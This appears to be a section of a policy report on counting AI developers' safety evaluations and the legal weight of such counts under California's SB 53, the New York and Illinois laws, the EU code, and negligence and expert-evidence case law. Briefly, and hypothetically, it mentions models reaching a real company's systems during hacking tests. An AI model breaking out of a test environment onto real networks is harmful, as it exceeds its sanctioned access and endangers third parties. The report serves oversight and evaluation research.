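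Suppose that models from Meta and Google each reached a real company's systems during a hacking test by Irregular. The summer sheet lists Irregular as a tester for Meta but not for Google, so the incidents would confirm the entry for Meta and reveal an unlisted tester for Google. This wouldn't prove that Google had concealed anything, since Irregular might have tested a different model or started after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The researcher would need the test date and the model's name before changing the table.

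An incident is good evidence that a particular test was run, but incidents are a poor guide to how widely tests are used. A hacking exercise can escape onto a real network, but a multiple-choice virology test can't, so a count based on incidents would overstate the share of hacking tests and miss most biology tests. It would also leave out careful testers, whose tests rarely go wrong.

### What the laws require

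California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

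A large developer must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the steps the developer took under its framework, its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the same summaries, according to the Future of Life Institute. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026).

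The table sets out the main documents that these laws and the European code produce.

| Document | What it covers | Starting date | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | 1 January 2026 | Everyone, with trade secrets and sensitive information removed |
| California risk summary, normally every three months | Catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models | 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
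| Illinois annual audit | Whether the developer met its duties under its safety framework | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer qualifies if later | Everyone gets a summary and a redacted copy |
| European Model Report | Full evaluation results and methods | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement due a year later | The AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |

#### California's reports and the existing system cards

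The first public reports required by law may closely resemble the system cards developers already publish. ZwillGen, a law firm, writes that a developer can meet California's requirement by publishing a system or model card. The card and the legal report may therefore be the same document, so a researcher can't count them as two pieces of evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the law codifies what large companies already claimed to do, so developers that were publishing detailed cards may have had little to add.

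SB 53 may nonetheless have affected the trend in the counts. It took effect between the winter and summer editions of the AI Safety Index, and in the same period Meta went from a bare statement about biological testing of Llama 4 to a long report on Muse Spark. Meta may have published more because the law required it, because its testing had improved or because it wanted better grades. The first explanation fits what developers told Reuel and colleagues about regulation, but the two reports don't contain enough evidence to confirm it.

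The law makes false statements riskier. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false statement about compliance, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so embarrassment might matter more than the fine.

SB 53 makes it easier to count the use of outside evaluators, but helps little with counting named tests. Because a large developer must describe the involvement of outside evaluators, a report that omits the subject suggests either that there were none or that the developer has broken the law. This doesn't yet apply to xAI's blank, because the Grok 4.1 card dates from November 2025, before the law took effect. For tests, the law requires only a summary of the assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so a developer whose framework doesn't mention uplift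 trials can write a complete summary without saying whether it ran one. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive information, two of the main reasons for leaving out details.

Deciding which companies must report can also be difficult, because the threshold depends on training compute, which Wan and colleagues found to be among the subjects that companies disclose least. If a company publishes neither its training compute nor a transparency report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. The thresholds may also change, since California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

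The Future of Life Institute limited its capability sheet to publicly released models because companies say too little about internal use. Large developers must now report on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in quarterly summaries, which could fill this gap for the state. But Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes these filings as confidential, so they can't help anyone who counts from published documents.

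#### Whether anyone checks

Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about how much verification it provides. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while government bodies have the power to check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

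The critics have the better case on whether reported tests took place as described. A power to investigate is useful once someone suspects a problem, but a plausible description of a test that nobody ran would give little cause for suspicion. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. They also leave basic choices, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed frameworks should be, for the state to work out during implementation. Their report is well informed but not entirely detached. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

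Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI over its life cycle, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These views are compatible, because a disclosure law can be a sensible start and still leave researchers relying on the developer's word.

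Illinois goes furthest towards an independent check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer published under the law. The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, and the developer then has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy of the full report.

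Such an audit could show whether a developer ran the tests that its framework promised. It would be less useful for comparing developers, because each auditor measures a company against that company's own framework. A firm whose framework says it "may" use red-teaming could pass without doing any, while a firm that ran a promised uplift trial late could fail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that make developers implement and publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If more states follow, the sample of frameworks will grow, but differences between firm and optional commitments will matter even more.

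#### Europe's fuller but private reports

European Model Reports contain far more detail than California's summaries. The AI Office could use the reports to count methods under the strict rule for treating two tests as one, but outside researchers normally won't see them.

The code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the developer has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or couldn't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Mistral has signed the code, but the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing of Mistral Large 3. The company may qualify for an exception, may have reported the testing privately or may not have done it, and the AI Office is in a position to know which.

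### Where these sources change the counts

For the developers that publish the most, the other sources largely match the public counts. Outside testers were involved in hacking tests for four of the five developers that reported such exercises, which suggests the total is reliable. The Transparency Index also supports the finding that developers disclose the existence of tests far more readily than the methods used.

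The corrections come from developers that publish little. Survey answers raised the count of developers known to use outside testers in winter 2025 from three of eight to five. They could also raise the minimum count of developers that test for hacking in summer 2026 from five of nine (56%) to six (67%), if the outside evaluation of offensive hacking that Z.ai reported for GLM-4.6 is included. A strict count should leave that evaluation out and label it "mentioned only", because it concerned an earlier model and the entry names no test.

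The count of zero new human uplift trials on flagship models is harder to check. The institute's survey has no section on these trials, the Californian summaries don't have to mention them, and an outside group may run one without testing any company's latest model. The European Model Reports should list any trials that signatories ran and relied on, so the AI Office may already know whether the count is correct.

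## How much a count proves about established practice in law

A count of reported use measures how often developers run a test. In law, the issue is more often whether people in the field accept the test as good enough, and the two don't always match. All five developers that publish detailed results report a hacking exercise, yet Anthropic has acknowledged that models have saturated nearly all capture-the-flag tests. A developer that ran only a hacking exercise would be following common practice, but few specialists would call its testing sufficient. Every biosecurity specialist might think some models need a human uplift trial, and the count of new trials on flagship models could still be zero because trials are slow and expensive.

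American courts had to deal with this gap long before AI. The case that lawyers still cite most often concerns two tugboats.

### Two tugs and the weather forecast

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* headed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. A gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. A government station had broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had received them. Four other tugs with similar tows had set out the same afternoon and taken shelter behind the Delaware breakwater. The cargo owners argued that a tug without a working radio was unseaworthy, although no statute required these tugs to carry one.

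In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), relied on something close to a count. The master of one of the tugs that took shelter testified that 90% of the tugs working along the coast had radios. Many of the sets belonged to the masters and not to the tug owners, but Coxe included them. He found the use of radio "almost a universal practice" and held that owners had a duty to supply working sets.

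The appeals court reached the same result without accepting the trial court's count. In *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that only one company equipped its tugs with radios, while the others relied on their crews, so on his reading there was no custom at all. The trial judge had thought the practice nearly universal. Both courts had the same testimony but applied different rules for what to count.

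The tug owner lost despite the disagreement, because Hand did not think the duty depended on custom. He reasoned that what most people do is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Lawyers mostly quote the case for that broad statement. The decision didn't depend on it, because some operators had thought radios necessary, and the court concluded that they were right and the others "too slack". The court also took into account that a set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that a tug pulling half a mile of barges could manoeuvre very little and had no other way to learn of the danger.

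In a negligence case, a critic who points to three firms that have run an uplift trial has a better argument than lawyers who point to seven that report none. But the critic still has to address cost, because the eight-week, 153-participant trial that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) co-funded is hard to compare with buying a radio. The reasoning fits cheaper precautions much better, such as running an existing set of virology questions on a version of the model that doesn't refuse them.

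Both tugs had a radio on board, but the *Hooper*'s was practically useless before the voyage began, and the *Montrose*'s was a home-made set in poor order. A count of tugs with radios would have included both. Similarly, a developer that runs a well-known test with weak elicitation counts as an adopter, but being counted is no defence if the test could not have detected the danger.

The claimants also had to show that a working radio would have made a difference. The master of the *Montrose* admitted he would certainly have gone into the breakwater if he had received the forecasts, and the master of the *Hooper* said he quite likely would have. Someone suing an AI developer over a missing test would face a similar question about whether the result would have changed the release. Counts of reported use hardly help answer it, because they seldom record what developers did with their results.

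#### How much weight later courts gave to custom

A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove it, but judges have disagreed about whether that includes proving what the rest of the industry does. In *Poignant v. United States* (1955), two judges seemed to require the injured person to show that comparable ships "generally" had the equipment in question. They qualified this in a footnote, and the third judge wrote separately to explain what Hand (1932) had decided.

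Most of the later rulings treat custom only as evidence. In *Venable v. A/S Det Forenede Dampskibsselskab* (1967), a dispute over how a ship's crew had stowed barrels of tobacco, a federal judge in Virginia told the jury that it could consider the trade's customs but that they were "not conclusive or binding". An Illinois court held in 1995 that following custom suggests due care but does not prove it.

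*Helling v. Carey* (1974), a later case that cites the Second Circuit, is a closer parallel because it concerns a screening test. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, so a count would have found almost none who had adopted the practice. The Supreme Court of Washington State nevertheless held doctors negligent for omitting the test.

Courts rarely find that a whole trade has lagged in adopting precautions, and a federal appeals court cautioned in 1996 that judges should not do so without good reason. A count therefore matters most at its extremes. If eight of nine developers run a test, the ninth will have trouble explaining why it didn't. If none does, the claimant needs strong independent evidence that all of them should have. If three or five of the nine do, the case depends on cost, danger and expert opinion.

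### Proving that scientists accept a method

The law of evidence has a more direct test of acceptance. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. General acceptance remained the common standard in federal courts for the next 70 years, according to the US National Academies. The standard governs which expert evidence a court will hear. It doesn't create a duty to use any method, but a lawyer who wants to show that the field accepts a test would need similar proof.

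Parties usually prove general acceptance with expert testimony, published research and earlier rulings. The National Academies point out that courts sometimes relied on a "self-validating expert", who in effect vouched for a technique on their own authority. A published count is clearly better than that, because an opponent can check its entries against the same system cards.

*Frye* concerns acceptance among scientists, but a table of developers covers firms. A university virologist who thinks the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is badly designed belongs to the relevant field but would not appear in the table. A tick also doesn't show that a firm's scientists, rather than its marketing staff, approve of the test. A party relying on a count under *Frye* would need to add surveys of specialists or a review of the literature. It would also need to define the field fairly, because a field made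 up only of people who already use a technique will nearly always accept it.

The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects. General acceptance became one consideration among several. Judges may also look at whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been through peer review, how often it produces errors, and whether standards control how people use it. The party that offers the expert has to show that the evidence is reliable. (California's state courts kept a general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques, so the answer can depend on where the case is heard.)

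Wide use is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to pass under *Daubert*. Even if many firms had used the single-answer version of SecureBio's virology questions, a lawyer could challenge a safety claim based on it because it had failed to separate o1 from o3.

*Daubert* also applies to the witness who presents the count, so the opposing side can ask about the counting method's error rate. A witness who had two people read every card separately can answer with their kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. The question is much harder for a witness who ran a keyword search, especially if the search counted Claude Opus 4.7 as having an uplift trial that its card doesn't report.

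### How European regulators compare factories

Under EU environmental law, public authorities do this work, rather than the two sides in a lawsuit. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires national authorities to base permits for large industrial plants on "best available techniques". A technique is available if it is developed enough in scale that the sector could use it viably, both economically and technically, and best if it is the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of users, and a technique can qualify even if no plant in the operator's own country uses it.

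To find these techniques, the European Commission organises an exchange of information between member states, industry and environmental groups. The main steps are roughly these:

1. A technical working group agrees on which processes and pollutants to examine.
2. Individual plants fill in questionnaires on their equipment, operating conditions and measured emissions.
3. A bureau in Seville drafts a reference document, and the working group argues over which techniques qualify. Members who disagree can put a reasoned dissent on record.
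4. The Commission adopts conclusions that usually include the range of emissions a plant can achieve with those techniques.
5. National authorities set permit limits that keep emissions within the range.

An authority can set a looser limit if an assessment shows that a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit. The burden therefore differs from the one in a negligence case, because regulators and industry set the benchmark before anything goes wrong and a plant must justify departing from it.

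If the AI Office ran a similar exchange, one well-documented uplift trial could be enough to put the method forward. Nine ticks beside a benchmark's name would not be enough, because ticks don't show cost or results. The office is well placed to try this, since the Model Reports it receives under the European code already contain much of the detail that the questionnaires collect from factories.

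The exercise would be harder in the AI industry because there is no agreed unit for how much danger a virology test would catch, whereas factories report emissions in common units, such as milligrams per cubic metre of gas. Regulators might have to use a substitute, such as how often a test finds an ability that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. An average over six AI developers could let each work out a good deal about the others, while an average over dozens of cement works reveals little about any one of them.

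### What California's law says about best practice

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) gives counts a smaller role than its vocabulary suggests. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" several subjects, including incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The definitions at the start of the law don't include "industry-consensus best practices".

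The clause requires a developer to describe an approach. A developer would arguably satisfy it by stating in its framework that staff review Frontier Model Forum papers every year and adopt what they consider suitable, even if it then adopted very little. A regulator who showed that eight of nine developers run a certain test would not have proved that the ninth broke the clause by omitting it.

However, a developer's own promises can make the count legally relevant. The law also requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework. If the framework commits the firm to testing "in line with industry best practice", the state can ask what that practice was at the time and use a count as evidence of what the firm promised. Cautious lawyers will presumably keep such phrases vague or leave them out.

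"Consensus" may also call for evidence of agreement rather than of similar practice. Five developers that each run a hacking exercise have not necessarily agreed on anything. The FMF's advice to use several tests together when judging a hacking threshold is closer to a consensus, because the FMF represents several developers. For this clause, advice in an FMF paper could therefore be stronger evidence than a count of developers that use a method.

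The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. It evidently did not think a best practice had to be universal. But the finding concerns frameworks in general, and a court would have to stretch it to cover specific evaluations such as the VCT or Cybench.

A separate clause on public reporting encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices, but expressly does not require them to. A developer therefore doesn't break the law just by publishing a less detailed system card than its rivals, provided the card contains the required summaries.

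### Few developers and fewer separate decisions

There are so few relevant developers that one firm can noticeably change the share adopting a practice, and lawmakers can shrink the group further. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections to the bill.

An expert can describe the uncertainty in a small count better with bounds based on stated assumptions than with a pollster's margin of error, because the uncertainty comes from silent firms and doubtful entries. For five adopters out of nine, a standard formula for a 95% range (the Wilson interval) gives about 27% to 81%. That range would be right if the nine were a random sample from a large population of developers, but they were chosen deliberately and are closer to the whole population. The lower part of the range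 is also impossible for them, since 27% of nine is fewer than three users and five have already reported the test.

A separate problem is that firms may influence one another's decisions. In the tug case, four tugs took shelter, and Hand wrote that courts seldom have such good evidence of what impartial experts think, because the tugs' masters had formed their opinions on the spot and acted on them. But the masters did not make four separate judgements about the weather. One told Coxe that seeing two other tugs head for the breakwater had considerably influenced him, and another had seen three go in ahead of him.

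Adoption by several firms is stronger evidence that a test is sound if the firms decided separately. Suppose a careful firm adopts a sound test 70% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, and a reader initially thinks a test is equally likely to be either. After one firm adopts the test, the probability that it is sound is 70%. After three firms adopt it, the probability is 93% if they decided separately (0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³)), but still 70% if the second and third simply copied the first.

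Shared evaluators, shared funding and common policy templates can all lead AI developers to adopt the same tests without arriving at them independently. These links don't make the tests bad, and a firm may copy a rival's method because its own scientists studied it and found it convincing.

How much copying weakens a count of the firms using a method depends on the point in dispute. It matters little under the European code's definition of best practice, because a firm that copied a method and stands by it has accepted it. If the issue is whether the test detects danger, as it would be under *Daubert* or in an argument about the state of the art, three firms that copied the same decision provide little more evidence than one firm would.

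### What happens when developers know that someone is counting

Counts can also change the behaviour they measure. Suppose a regulator requires all nine developers in an industry to run any test that a majority of them report. Four have reported an expensive laboratory trial, and a fifth has run one but hasn't decided whether to report it. Reporting it would raise the share from 44% to 56% and oblige the firm to pay for trials on future models. The firm can prevent this by leaving the trial out of its report, whereas one firm's choice would rarely decide the result in an industry with hundreds of firms.

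Developers could also report their testing freely but settle on an easy test. A multiple-choice question set costs little, runs overnight and counts as an evaluation. If every firm adopted the same one, it would soon look like established practice. Counting kinds of test, with a minimum standard for each, makes this harder, but it would give firms a reason to lobby over the standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting federal agencies set binding standards, which could draw on best practices "emerging from industry commitments". The proposal is appealing because the firms have already said that they can do these things. But it would also make every voluntary promise a possible future obligation, so a lawyer reviewing a draft framework would have good reason to change "will" to "may". That change would make the next edition of the framework weaker evidence of established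 practice than the last.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the law also protects firms that follow common practice. If following custom suggests due care, a developer that is sued will want to show that its testing was normal for the industry, which it can do only if other developers have reported theirs. Firms that already pay for an expensive test also have a reason to publicise it, since a legal duty to run the test would impose the same cost on their competitors.

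The reply is right about the value of reports but less convincing about who will write them. A developer can prove its own testing in court from unpublished internal records, so the reports it needs are those of other firms. Each developer therefore gains most if its rivals disclose and it stays silent, which gives little reason to expect that everyone will disclose. The protection is also weakest for the first firms to adopt a costly method, because they have no custom to follow yet. A law would reward reporting much more strongly if it limited the protection to tests that a developer had described publicly before the dispute began.

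SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to omit some information without notice. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly delete a promised test. If it redacts part of a required report, it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. These rules don't cover a test that a firm never put in its framework. Legislators also dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030 and might have found such tests.

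So far the danger is mostly theoretical. None of the published counts includes a known case of a developer dropping a test to avoid creating a duty. But such a decision would hardly show up in the counts, and developers have had little reason to make one because the counts have had little legal force. If a regulator collected the figures confidentially from every developer, as the Commission does from factories, developers would no longer gain by keeping quiet about a test, though they could still avoid the duty by not running it.

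### What an expert witness should state beside a count

A judge who sees "five of nine" on a slide has no way of knowing how many choices went into it. An expert who presents such a figure should state:

1. The legal standard at issue, and whether the count is evidence that a method is feasible, that it is common, or that specialists accept it.
2. Which developers are in the group, who chose them and why, and what the share would be under the most plausible alternative group.
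3. The coding rule, with the date on which the expert wrote it down, and every entry that a reasonable reader might have coded differently.
4. The model, version and document behind each entry, with a saved and dated copy of the document.
5. The number of developers that reported the method, that said they did not use it, that were unclear and that said nothing, followed by the range these numbers allow under each assumption about silence.
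6. How many people coded the documents, and how often they disagreed before discussing their answers.
7. Any contractor, funder, template or joint study that connects the adopters, and how many separate decisions the expert thinks the total represents.
8. What each developer did with the result, if anyone outside the firm knows, and whether its elicitation was good enough for the test to mean much.
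9. What the method costs in money, time and specialist staff, and whether the developer in the case could have afforded it.
10. Who paid for the count, and whether the expert has designed, sold or recommended any of the methods in it.
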